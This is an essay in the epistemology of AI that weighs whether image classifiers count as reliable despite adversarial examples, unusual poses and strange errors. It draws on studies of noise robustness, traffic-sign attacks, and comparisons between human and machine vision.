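In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give the general explanation that two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. They cite Fawzi and colleagues, who found that linear and quadratic classifiers are more robust to random changes than to the worst change by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of input values. For this image, √n is about 388.

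Real networks are not linear, so the calculation needs to be checked on them. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 45 networks, each to distinguish two of the classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each test image that a network labelled correctly, they looked for a change in one calculated direction that would flip the label. They found one for about 70% to nearly 100% of these images, depending on the pair of classes.

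They then tried 2,000 random changes on every image they had managed to flip. When the random changes were the same length as the calculated change that had worked, at most 0.26% of the test images for any pair of classes were flipped by even one of the 2,000. At five times the length, the figure was typically still under 5%. At ten times the length, a person has trouble making out the aeroplane in one of their illustrations, but the network usually still classifies it correctly. At this noise level, they report that 0.0415% of the 2,000 changes misled the network for a cat and 0.002% for an aeroplane. Those percentages would each amount to less than one change, so the figures are probably proportions, equivalent to 83 changes for the cat and 4 for the aeroplane.

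Training the networks on images with random noise had little effect on how easily calculated changes misled them, and heavy noise lowered their ordinary accuracy. A developer who tests with noise and finds almost no errors may therefore gain no protection against such changes by training with more noise.

### The same effect in theory

Sutton and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of robustness can separate in this way. In their simplest model, each class of data fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are a distance 2ε apart. The classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. If the data are spread evenly through the balls, three bounds hold in n dimensions:

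- The classifier labels a random point correctly with probability at least 1 − ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
- For a random point, a misleading change of length at most δ exists with probability at least 1 − ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2).
- A random point with a random change of length up to δ gets the wrong label with probability at most (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

The last two hold when δ is larger than ε, and the second also needs δ to be at most 1 + ε.

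If ε = 0.05, the centres are only 0.1 apart. In two dimensions the balls would be discs that overlapped almost completely, and the classifier would do little better than guessing. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions the overlap contains only a tiny part of each ball, so the classifier is right at least 98.9% of the time. A deliberately chosen change of length 0.1 can mislead it on at least 98.9% of points, while random changes of up to that length cause errors at most 4.2% of the time. With 150,528 values, even random changes of length 2.5 cause an error less than once in four million tries.

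The small gap between the centres matters. Sutton and colleagues also looked at data filling two half-balls that touch along their flat sides, and there random changes caused errors fairly often, however many dimensions there were. A gap gives every typical point a small margin that random noise rarely crosses but a chosen change easily does. Increasing the distance between the classes can therefore make a weakness harder to detect without removing it.

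### What this does to Buijsman's ratio

If every image near the user's picture counts equally, a classifier like these is almost perfectly reliable over that range, although someone could fool it on nearly any picture. Adversarial images are too small a share of the range to affect the ratio. The ratio over all possible images is low because of static, and adversarial images are too small a share of those images to have lowered it. If images are counted this way, Buijsman didn't need adversarial images for his first premise, and they pose little problem for his argument afterwards.

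"Too many" failures can't mean a fixed number of images. If only one in a billion billion of the 3^150,528 images nearest to the user's picture were a failure, there would be more than 10^71,800 failures, far more than any fixed number that sounds like too many.

We could look for a standard between the average change and the worst one. Sutton and colleagues call a classifier f ε-stable at an image x if f(x + s) = f(x) for every change s of length up to ε. It is ε-stable with confidence v if, for a random change s of at most that length,

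P(f(x + s) = f(x)) ≥ v.

A tester can make this second standard stricter by raising v towards 1, or by making k random changes and failing the classifier if any of them misleads it. If each change misleads it with probability p, the classifier fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p equal to one in a million, that is 0.2% with 2,000 changes and 63% with a million. But the linear classifier would pass with any number of changes that a tester could run, because random changes will not reach 194 standard deviations in practice. Unless something guides the search for misleading changes, such standards stay close to the average case.

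The content condition can also change whether a process counts as reliable. Suppose the user's picture is an altered image of a horse that the classifier labels "dog". Most similar images are ordinary pictures of horses, which the classifier labels correctly, so her false belief would come from a reliable process if similarity of input alone set the range. The content condition excludes those pictures because they neither show dogs nor get the label "dog". Only false outputs remain, so her ratio is 0%.

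Buijsman's condition reaches that verdict too easily, even if the verdict seems right here. It would rate any false output of "dog" 0% reliable if no similar picture really shows a dog, however rarely the classifier makes that kind of mistake. Users could then have justified false beliefs only where the range of pictures is wide enough to include some real dogs. Buijsman forbids choosing the range by where the classifier succeeds, but in such cases his condition comes close to choosing it by where the classifier fails.

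### Why one nearby failure is too strict a standard

No classifier could meet a standard that counts a single nearby failure as enough to make it unreliable, as someone worried about attacks might propose, without a limit on "nearby". Turnbull and Čevora (2023) explain why in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*. If inputs vary continuously and there are two or more labels, there must be a boundary between the labels, and points on either side of it can be as close together as you like but get different labels. Turnbull and Čevora apply this to any classifier, including people.

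Limiting the distance helps less than one would expect. Bastounis and colleagues describe points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, correctly labeled "north" or "south" by the sign of the first coordinate. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the average square of the first coordinate is 1/n. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, then implies that the first coordinate is at least n^(−1/4) in size with probability at most 1/√n. With n = 150,528, at least 99.7% of points are within about 0.051 of the boundary, although two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. Even a perfect classifier would therefore change its label after a small change to almost any point.

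In this example, though, the label should change, because the point has moved from north to south. The perfect classifier makes no errors. Showing that small changes to an input alter a classifier's output proves that there are failures nearby only if the correct label stays the same, as it does when a slightly altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog. Mathematical results about unavoidable instability often concern changed outputs, so they don't by themselves show that errors are unavoidable.

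Turnbull and Čevora also argue that unstable points take up a shrinking share of the space as image resolution rises. They take a small ball near the boundary, together with its shifted, reflected and rotated copies, and show that the total volume of these balls tends to zero. The argument is less convincing for the boundary as a whole. In the case of the sphere, for example, nearly every point lies close to the boundary in many dimensions. The safer claim is that a small random change rarely alters the label, which the experiments on real networks support.

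### Measuring the worst case

Engineers usually limit the size of the change and measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both before and after every permitted change. The aeroplane-and-cat network of Sutton and colleagues labelled 95.2% of its test images correctly, and they found a misleading change for 86.1% of those. Its robust accuracy for changes of length up to 5 is therefore at most 13%. The smallest misleading changes they found had an average length of only 1.2, but robust accuracy would still be higher under a much tighter limit.

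Such a figure is an upper bound, because a better search might find more failures. That has been a serious problem in practice. Bastounis and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini, formerly of Google DeepMind, who says that defences published at leading conferences were surprisingly easy to overcome. They also quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which describes progress in both attack and defence "without a clear winner". They themselves say that vulnerability to adversarial attacks seems to be present in all convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, and to affect almost any image.

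The best-known defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out as two nested problems. For each training image, a search looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce that damage:

minimize over θ: the average over images of max L(f_θ(x + s), y), where s ranges over the permitted changes.

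Madry and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits to resist small adversarial changes. When they later allowed changes large enough to mislead it, many of those changes made sense to a person. For example, deleting part of the loop of a 9 turned it into a 7 or a 4. An error on such an image is much weaker evidence against a classifier than an error caused by faint noise, because the right answer may have changed too.

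Theory doesn't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and stable. Bastounis and colleagues describe data for which every accurate network of a given size is vulnerable to attack, but a larger network is both accurate and stable. They also warn that, in some settings, restricting a network's sensitivity to small changes must lower its accuracy. They conclude that regulators' general demands for reliability, with no quantities attached, must take into account the results showing that instability is sometimes inevitable. A rule that requires resilience to attacks, such as the one in the AI Act, therefore needs a standard that specifies which input changes count.

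### What 97% of poses means

Failures that need no attacker are a more direct threat to the user. Buijsman's evidence for them includes a claim that a vision system misclassified 97% of possible poses of vehicles. The figure comes from Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018). *Strike (with) a Pose* tested a Google classifier called Inception-v3 on pictures made from 30 three-dimensional computer models, 20 of vehicles and 10 of street objects such as traffic lights. The pictures showed each object in a large number of random poses, against a plain background and under three kinds of lighting. The classifier's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%, and subtracting that from 100% gives the 97%.

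The failure rate is a share of a space of poses that the researchers defined. They made every angle of rotation equally likely and let the object be anywhere from very close to the camera to far away, as long as its centre was within the frame. The space therefore includes buses standing on their front ends, tiny distant buses, and buses so close that most of the vehicle is out of view. People can recognize many of the misclassified pictures, and the researchers found real photographs of some of the odd poses, but all poses are not equally common on real roads.

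The classifier did much better on ordinary views: it was right 83.23% of the time when the objects were upright, at three distances and turned in steps of 30 degrees. Buijsman overstates this result by describing its performance on typical positions as perfect. If one vehicle in a thousand on a road were in a random pose and the rest in ordinary ones, the figures for random and ordinary poses would give an overall accuracy of about 83.2%, almost the same as on ordinary views alone. At a scrapyard where half the vehicles lay in random poses, accuracy would be about 43%.

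Alcorn and colleagues also found misclassifications after rotations as small as 10.31 degrees of yaw (turning left or right), 8.02 of pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and 9.17 of roll (leaning to one side). A vehicle on a steep hill with a 14% gradient is pitched by about 8 degrees. Because these are the smallest changes they report, they show that some failures lie close to correctly labelled poses, but not that a classifier usually fails on hills.

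The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* places this study on the boundary between research on attacks and research on unusual inputs. It describes an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters and can change an object's pose without limit. But the 97% failure rate came from random poses, with no attacker, whereas random changes to pixels almost never mislead a classifier. A pose consists of only six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, so a random change is not spread across thousands of irrelevant directions. Whether failures fill the range of possible inputs therefore depends on whether we describe that range by pixels or by pose.

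Of the poses that misled Inception-v3, 99.9% also misled AlexNet and 99.4% misled ResNet-50, two other networks with the same training data. These figures are less convincing evidence of a shared weakness than they seem, because a network that gets 97% of all random poses wrong would get about 97% of these wrong even if its errors were unrelated to Inception-v3's. The 75.5% that misled YOLOv3, an object detector with different training data, may be more informative, although the same caution applies. Training on the misleading poses didn't help much with new models of the same kinds of object. All of these results are for networks of 2018, so they explain why Buijsman was worried but don't show how often a current classifier would fail.

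### Difficult photographs in ordinary use

The photographs collected by Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to ordinary use, because people had taken and uploaded them. Classifiers of the time usually identified at least 90% of ordinary pictures of the same 200 kinds of object correctly. After filtering, 11% of the dragonfly photographs remained. This gives a rough idea of how common difficult photographs are, but the details of the filter suggest that the failure rate could be higher.

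Hendrycks and colleagues ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten different crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if any crop got the right label, or if either version gave the right label a confidence above 15%. A user gets only one label per picture, and some of the discarded photographs would have got a wrong label in a single attempt. Counting those would raise the estimate above 11%, while excluding mislabelled and unclear photographs would lower it. Whichever effect is larger, failures of this kind clearly also happened outside the laboratory.

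Where these failures occur depends heavily on image backgrounds. The classifiers tended to associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Suppose a classifier outputs "hummingbird" whenever an image contains a feeder. It would do well on photographs that people post online, since few people post an empty feeder. But if a camera pointed at a feeder took 100 pictures a day and 10 contained a hummingbird, the classifier would be right 10% of the time, even though nobody had attacked it.

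*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) tested the role of backgrounds more directly. ResNet classifiers correctly labeled about 5% of the images in the original collection. A method using object detection did significantly better, which suggests that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are one important cause of the errors. The researchers also made a new collection by removing the backgrounds by hand, so that others could study the objects alone.

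Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training, which protects a classifier against tiny changes, lowered accuracy on these photographs. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and changing the network's design helped more. A buyer who compared classifiers only by robust accuracy might therefore choose one that failed more often on the photographs her users submit.

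If "plausible" means likely to occur, images of dragonflies on cluttered backgrounds matter more to the user's belief than images with invisible noise, even when the noisy image is far closer to the user's own. This is another reason for Buijsman to weight similar images by how often they occur.

### How likely is an attack?

We can apply Vandenburgh's view, that only sufficiently likely attacks matter, to a success rate. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of ordinary inputs and 10% of attacked ones, and a share q of all inputs has been attacked. Its accuracy in use is

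0.95(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.95 − 0.85q.

If justification requires 90%, the classifier meets the requirement if attackers have altered at most about 5.9% of the inputs. The table compares it with a hypothetical classifier that adversarial training has made less accurate on ordinary inputs (85%) but more accurate on attacked ones (60%).

| Share of inputs attacked | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
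|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 1% | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 78% | 80% |
| 100% | 10% | 60% |

The adversarially trained classifier is better only when attackers alter more than about 17% of the inputs. The share is rarely close to that high in a photo-sorting app, but it might be in a filter for forbidden images, because the people who submit such images want to get past the filter.

A single value of q can hide large differences between users. With q at 1%, the classifier's accuracy is 94.2%, but if all the attacks target one hospital, the labels a doctor gets there are far less accurate than that average. q can also change once people rely on the system. Nobody has a reason to fool a camera that controls nothing, so a year without recorded attacks is weak evidence about what will happen when the same camera controls a gate.

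As an exception, Vandenburgh thinks a classifier may have to resist attacks in general when nobody can secure its inputs and attackers are likely to be sophisticated. His examples are facial recognition and the detection of automated accounts on social media, where people have an interest in evading the system and can post what they like. The exception fits his main view well, since attacks are likely in these settings.

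If attackers can't be kept away from a system altogether, Turnbull and Čevora recommend limiting how often they can query it. That should make attacks less common, but it can't rule them out, because images that mislead one network often mislead others.

Estimating the risk requires a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who claim to study security should be able to justify their threat model with at least one sufficiently convincing example of a real system to which its assumptions apply. The examples needn't cover every possible threat, and researchers may consider future threats, but the paper calls an honest attempt to describe a realistic case "the bare minimum".

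Invisible changes often fail this test. An attacker who wants a passport gate to take him for someone else can alter his appearance, but he probably can't adjust individual pixels inside the camera. If no guard is watching, he might not need to keep the change small either. Bastounis and colleagues mention printed patches and brightly coloured spectacles that have misled vision systems but are obvious to anyone nearby. Pictures containing such objects can be far from the original by any pixel distance, so a range of very similar inputs would leave them out, even though they may be the attacks people are most likely to attempt.

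So an attacker's ability to make the classifier fail affects the user's belief mainly through how often attackers actually make it fail. A designer has to decide before anyone knows q, and has good reason to assume that somebody will eventually try an attack that is cheap and profitable.

### Altered stop signs

Buijsman's example of taped stop signs is based on an experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

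The researchers had calculated the stickers to mislead that classifier, so the experiment is evidence about chosen changes and not about tape put on a sign at random. Random tape is a much larger change than faint noise and might well cause errors too, but someone would have to test that. The 84.8% is also a failure rate for a sign that already has the stickers. If one stop sign in 100,000 had them, and every sign appeared in the same number of frames, the stickers would add less than 0.001 percentage points to the error rate over all frames.

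*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon reported in reply that the attack on the classifier didn't carry over to detectors. A classifier like the one in the first experiment labels a picture of a sign, whereas a detector also has to find the sign in a whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reviews this dispute and observes that what works on digital images often doesn't work on physical objects. Its own attack puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the road sign untouched. Guarding the signs would not stop this attack, which is another reason to spell out what an attacker can change.

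*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The paper claimed this was the first demonstration of a physical attack on a commercial classification system. One car is limited evidence, however, and a broader test gave more mixed results.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025) reports the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Some existing attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems. But they didn't generalize to the others, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic work had suggested. The 100% figure from the laboratory therefore overstates the danger to most of these systems,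 although the overall rate understates it for a few.

The researchers think one major reason may be "spatial memorization", a design common in today's commercial systems. The name suggests that a system keeps a recognized sign in memory as the car moves on, instead of classifying each frame separately. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 84.8% of frames and the system needs to recognize the sign only once. If errors in different frames were independent, the attack would hide the sign in all of ten frames about 19% of the time, and in all of twenty about 4%. Errors in real frames aren't independent, since stickers that work at one distance will probably work a metre further on, so the attack would succeed more often than that.

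Memory can make a real sign harder to hide from the system, but it can also help an attack that makes the system see a sign that isn't there. If such an attack succeeds in 15% of frames, it has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent frames, and one success is enough if the system then remembers the false sign.

Testers also have to decide whether to count each frame or each whole encounter with a sign as one case. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* introduces measures of attack success that model how memory affects the system as a whole, which a count of misread frames can't do. The driver forms the belief that there is a stop sign ahead once per sign, so the relevant ratio for her counts encounters.

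## Serious errors, strange errors and the comparison with human vision

A success rate gives every wrong label the same weight. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that this is a mistake, because a single error can be bad enough to make us stop calling a classifier reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. He called such errors statistically insignificant but serious.

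*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the claim with a program that identifies crime suspects from their faces. The program has almost always been right, but then it picks out an innocent person. Someone who only counts errors will say the program is as reliable as before. Humphreys would say we now have grounds to call it unreliable. Investigators with DNA evidence might notice the mistake, but without such evidence, the program's output could decide the case.

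Humphreys gave no rule for telling serious errors from ordinary ones, and Durán assumes that the relevant experts will recognize the serious ones. An error might be serious because it does great harm or because it is bizarre. The wrong face match is harmful but not bizarre, since people also mistake strangers for one another.

Harm can be measured separately from reliability. Suppose program A is wrong in 1% of cases and each error does 1 unit of harm, while program B is wrong in 0.1% of cases and each error does 100 units. The average harm per case is 0.01 units for A and 0.1 for B, so B is worse to use although it is right more often. If B were wrong only once in 100,000 cases, its average harm would be 0.001 units, and it would be the better program. Harm alone therefore gives no reason to ignore how rare an error is.

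Withdrawing the verdict after the first serious error would also make reliability depend on how much people have used a program. A program that makes a serious error on average once in 100,000 cases has about a 95% chance of making at least one in its first 300,000 cases. An identical program that few people had used would probably still count as reliable. Humphreys could answer that the first error reveals a flaw that was there all along. In that case the error matters as evidence, and we need to know what it is evidence of.

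### Durán's defence

Durán holds a view called computational reliabilism. Like Goldman, he thinks that a reliable process justifies belief in its outputs, but he adds an account of the indicators by which people judge an algorithm reliable. Some indicators concern technical performance, such as test accuracy. Others concern the scientific concepts and methods built into the algorithm, or whether it has stood up to debate and testing by the people it affects. He traces serious errors to three kinds of fault in these indicators:

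- An *inadequate* indicator holds only under certain conditions. Tests on uncovered faces supported trust in face recognition until people began wearing masks during the pandemic.
- An *incorrect* indicator is the wrong kind of support. One network supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy, but no theory of crime connected the faces with the label.
- A *missing* indicator is a check that nobody made. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

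Durán also allows for random faults in a program's execution. If such a fault produces a serious error, he calls this epistemic bad luck, and we can still call the program reliable. To check whether an error was random, he proposes running the program at least twice under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same serious error, it is almost certainly systematic.

This test works for random faults. If a fault produces a particular wrong match once in a million runs, the chance that it does so in two independent runs is one in a trillion. But an ordinary image classifier is deterministic, so it always gives the same image the same label. It therefore repeats its errors on ordinary photographs as well as on adversarial images. By Durán's test, all these errors are systematic, including the 5% that a reliabilist accepts when she calls a classifier with 95% accuracy reliable.

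Rerunning a deterministic classifier on an image it got wrong does not help determine whether the error is confined to that image or affects many. The classifier repeats the error with probability 1 in either case, and by Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change the odds between them.

We would learn more by changing the image, and Durán's wording allows this, since he asks for similar inputs rather than identical ones. A tester could take ten new photographs of the wrongly identified man. If the program misidentifies him in nine, it has a problem with his face. If it misidentifies him in none, the problem may lie in the original picture. Even then, an attacker might be able to mislead the program at will, because calculated changes to an image can cause errors that ordinary variation almost never causes. To apply the test to classifiers, Durán would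 have to say how similar the new inputs should be, which is Buijsman's question about the range.

Sometimes nobody can repeat the run. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after about 37 seconds of flight because a number in software reused from Ariane 4 was too large to store in 16 bits. Durán says such cases call for a better indicator rather than a second run.

### Durán's remaining conditions

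For systematic errors, Durán sets out three more conditions. One is conditional reliability, which means that an indicator supports trust in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. For example, when people start wearing masks, we should suspend our trust in the face recognition program until they stop or someone adapts the program. Durán compares this to seeing a barn on a clear day and in fog. The comparison suits masks, which anyone can see, but an adversarial change may give users no sign that conditions have changed, so they wouldn't know when to suspend their trust.

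Durán's anti-defeat clause lets people rely on an indicator unless a better one is available that would make them give up the belief. For example, someone who trusts a classifier because of its ordinary test score should stop relying on that score if she learns that the classifier has low robust accuracy and that attacks are common where she uses it. Since a new indicator could lead to other serious errors, Durán adds that it must not be defeated by a further one. This is sensible advice, but, unlike Goldman's theory, it makes her justification depend on what information is available. A classifier's error rate stays the same whatever people decide about it, and Durán is mainly explaining when they should keep or change their verdict on an algorithm.

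Missing indicators are harder to deal with, because nobody knows what to look for. Durán proposes that the relevant community scrutinize the output, and this scrutiny can override the other indicators. For instance, doctors could have checked the NarxCare patient's medical history. He recommends this only for critical cases, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Any gain in accuracy would come from the program and its reviewers together, as with the rescue robot and its trained operators.

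Durán concedes that his conditions probably don't cover every serious error. He thinks such errors are a problem for every theory of when to believe algorithms, and worries that Humphreys expects more than any theory can provide. He points out that an error may be serious in one use and not in another. For example, BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to find medicines, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The drug relieved symptoms but can leave patients more susceptible to other viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán would still call the system reliable for other patients, restricting the range much as Buijsman does.

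### Errors that people would not make

Bizarre errors are harder for a reliabilist to explain away than harmful ones. Humphreys imagined a man, Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a photograph shows a cube. Very occasionally, he looks at a cube and calls it something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that this would undermine our confidence in Roger's other beliefs about cubes, and that the same applies to neural networks.

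Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, define a strange error by two features. It results from a change to the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and it would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the right answer. Not every adversarial failure is strange, since labelling a slightly altered husky "malamute" is not radically wrong. A strange error can also occur without an attacker. Rathkopf and Heinrichs mention the natural adversarial examples of Hendrycks and colleagues, although the definition fits these only loosely, because nobody changed the photographs.

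Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that people cannot foresee strange errors because they can't see which inputs will trigger them, and because a network may order labels by similarity quite differently than people do. To a person, "elephant" is close to "hippopotamus" and "cube" is far from both, but a network's second most likely label for a cube might be "hippopotamus". We have a rough idea of the mistakes other people make because we make similar ones, but we lack this background knowledge about machines. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that a success rate can't fully measure how well an output supports a belief.

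Rathkopf and Heinrichs give the example of an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI system that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. A simple reliabilist would side with the system, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the success rates settle the matter. But they also say it is unclear whether a mistake can be radical when there are only two possible answers, as there are here. A system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases would suit their argument better.

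Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss a remedy from Humphreys, which is to use a model only if its strangeness is limited. Its output for every possible input must be within a set distance of a correct description, with distances based on experts' judgments of similarity. They doubt that this would work, because no finite test can show that every input meets the requirement. A tester who finds no strange errors in 10,000 random images can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.03% of such images produce them. The rule might also lead people to replace accurate models with less accurate ones whose errors look more familiar.

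Vandenburgh replies that people make strange errors too. They can mistake painted papier-mâché for a barn, which is strange if we describe the world by what things are made of. He thinks the important question is how likely people are to encounter such errors. This seems right if we are asking how often a user's beliefs will be true. If the medical AI system makes 10 strange errors in 1,000 cases and the oncologist makes 50 familiar ones, a patient who knows nothing else has good reason to prefer the system.

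Still, a strange error can be evidence about the next case in a way that a familiar one isn't. If Roger calls a cube a hippopotamus, we may suspect that he has been relying on a shortcut, which is a reason to test him further. If we find nothing wrong, the strangeness of the old error gives little further reason to distrust him.

### The parity argument

Vandenburgh's reply suggests a more general argument, which we can state in four steps:

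1. Someone can fool human sight, for example by painting a mule to look like a zebra.
2. We don't call human sight unreliable merely because someone could fool it.
3. We should judge classifiers by the same standard, unless they differ from human sight in a way that matters to reliability.
4. So a classifier isn't unreliable merely because someone could fool it.

Vandenburgh uses the comparison with people to argue about safety, but it applies equally well to reliability. A critic will probably object to the third step, because an adversarial picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people. If subtle changes affect only machines, classifiers may differ from human vision in a way that matters.

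There is some theoretical reason to expect people to be vulnerable too. Ford and colleagues argued that any classifier, human or machine, has adversarial examples if its inputs have many dimensions and it makes some errors on inputs with ordinary noise. Even if they are right, the same images might not fool both, so researchers have tested people on images made to fool machines.

### What altered images do to people

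Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the main experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one, 38 people saw an altered picture very briefly and had to choose between its true label and the label the alteration was meant to produce, such as "dog" and "cat". For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same pattern added upside down, which destroys most of its effect on networks. They made errors between 4 and 9 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval) when the pattern was the right way up. The pattern could change a pixel by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, enough to hide some details, which may explain part of the difference.

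Other experiments used fainter patterns and no time limit. For example, 389 people saw pairs of almost identical pictures, such as two versions of the same omelette. The researchers had altered one version to make networks output "cat" and the other to make them output "truck". They asked participants which picture looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Someone unaffected by the patterns would choose the picture altered toward the named object half the time. On average, participants chose it about 55% to 57% of the time. Even when no pixel changed by more than two levels, they chose it on 52% of trials, which was reliably above chance.

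A network that the researchers hadn't used to design the patterns chose the expected label on 85.3% of the comparable trials. That is about 35 points above chance, roughly 18 times the participants' margin of about two points. Inattention explains little of this gap. If participants had guessed at random on a tenth of the trials, they would have chosen the expected label on only about 52.2% of the others.

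People still see the original object clearly, while the machines no longer identify it, so these choices were not mistakes about what the pictures showed (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for Google DeepMind). Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. People also made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures, even with changes of up to 16 levels.

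Participants responded to the adversarial patterns in the direction that the networks predicted, which is evidence against the idea that such patterns mean nothing to people. The researchers think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. But the effect is much too small to show that human vision is vulnerable in the same way. Patterns designed directly for the human brain might have a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues came closer to this by training a network to match face-selective neurons in macaques. Pictures altered using this network influenced both monkeys and people, but the changes were not subtle.

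### Objects in unusual poses

Unusual poses allow a fairer comparison because rotating an object is not designed to fool either people or AI models in particular. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made pictures of 51 kinds of object from three-dimensional models, without backgrounds. People and AI models chose between two labels for each picture. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing. They then saw the pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds on average to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

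| Viewer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing makes the gap between the networks and people look smaller than it is. A viewer who recognizes a share r of the objects and guesses between two answers for the rest scores r + (1 − r)/2 on average. On that assumption, the vision networks recognized about 34% of the objects in unusual poses, and people without a time limit recognized about 98%.

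The selection of pictures, by contrast, exaggerates the gap between people and networks. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. The five networks classified 54.2% of those correctly and 80.0% of the other 51. EfficientNet fails on roughly 14.5% of random poses, so if both groups of pictures are representative, the five networks would score about 76% on random poses (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2), which is still far below human accuracy.

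The last three rows are models that process both text and images. Gemini scores only about one picture in 96 lower than humans, so not all models have this weakness. Ollikka and colleagues can't say whether this is because Gemini works more like human vision or because it had different training data. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how current ones would do.

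Viewing time matters for unusual poses. An earlier study by Geirhos and colleagues found that networks were catching up with people on distorted images, but it showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues think this limit made people look less robust than they are. In their own experiment, however, people given unlimited time had already seen the same pictures briefly, and both labels were on the screen from the start. Those differences may account for some of the improvement with unlimited time, though Ollikka and colleagues expect the effect of having seen the pictures to be negligible.

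Giving people more time doesn't remove the effect of subtle alterations to images. In a version of Veerabadran and colleagues' first experiment that had no time limit, people choosing between "cat" and "dog" made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the comparison pictures.

### Are human errors rarer, easier to predict or easier to correct?

In the experiments, people made fewer errors than networks on pictures that are hard for networks, with Gemini as an exception, and a critic could use this against the parity argument. But rare failures hardly affect a success rate in use, as with the vehicles in odd poses. If one object in 100 were in an unusual pose, the five networks would still average about 99.3% in this two-choice task. So the difference in vulnerability makes classifiers less reliable than people only where difficult or altered pictures are common enough, which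 is consistent with the argument's conclusion.

The evidence that human errors are more predictable is weaker. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines gave to adversarial images, including collages and patterns like television static. If so, people can foresee strange errors to some extent. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for factors such as which labels people could choose from. Even someone who can guess the label a machine gave to an image that fooled it may be unable to predict which images will fool it.

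Networks can predict one another's errors better than people can. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with a score called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 58% of the pictures (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agree on 79% instead, κ is 0.5. The five networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with those of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds, and human errors were less predictable overall. Machine errors may therefore follow a regular pattern even when they seem strange to a person.

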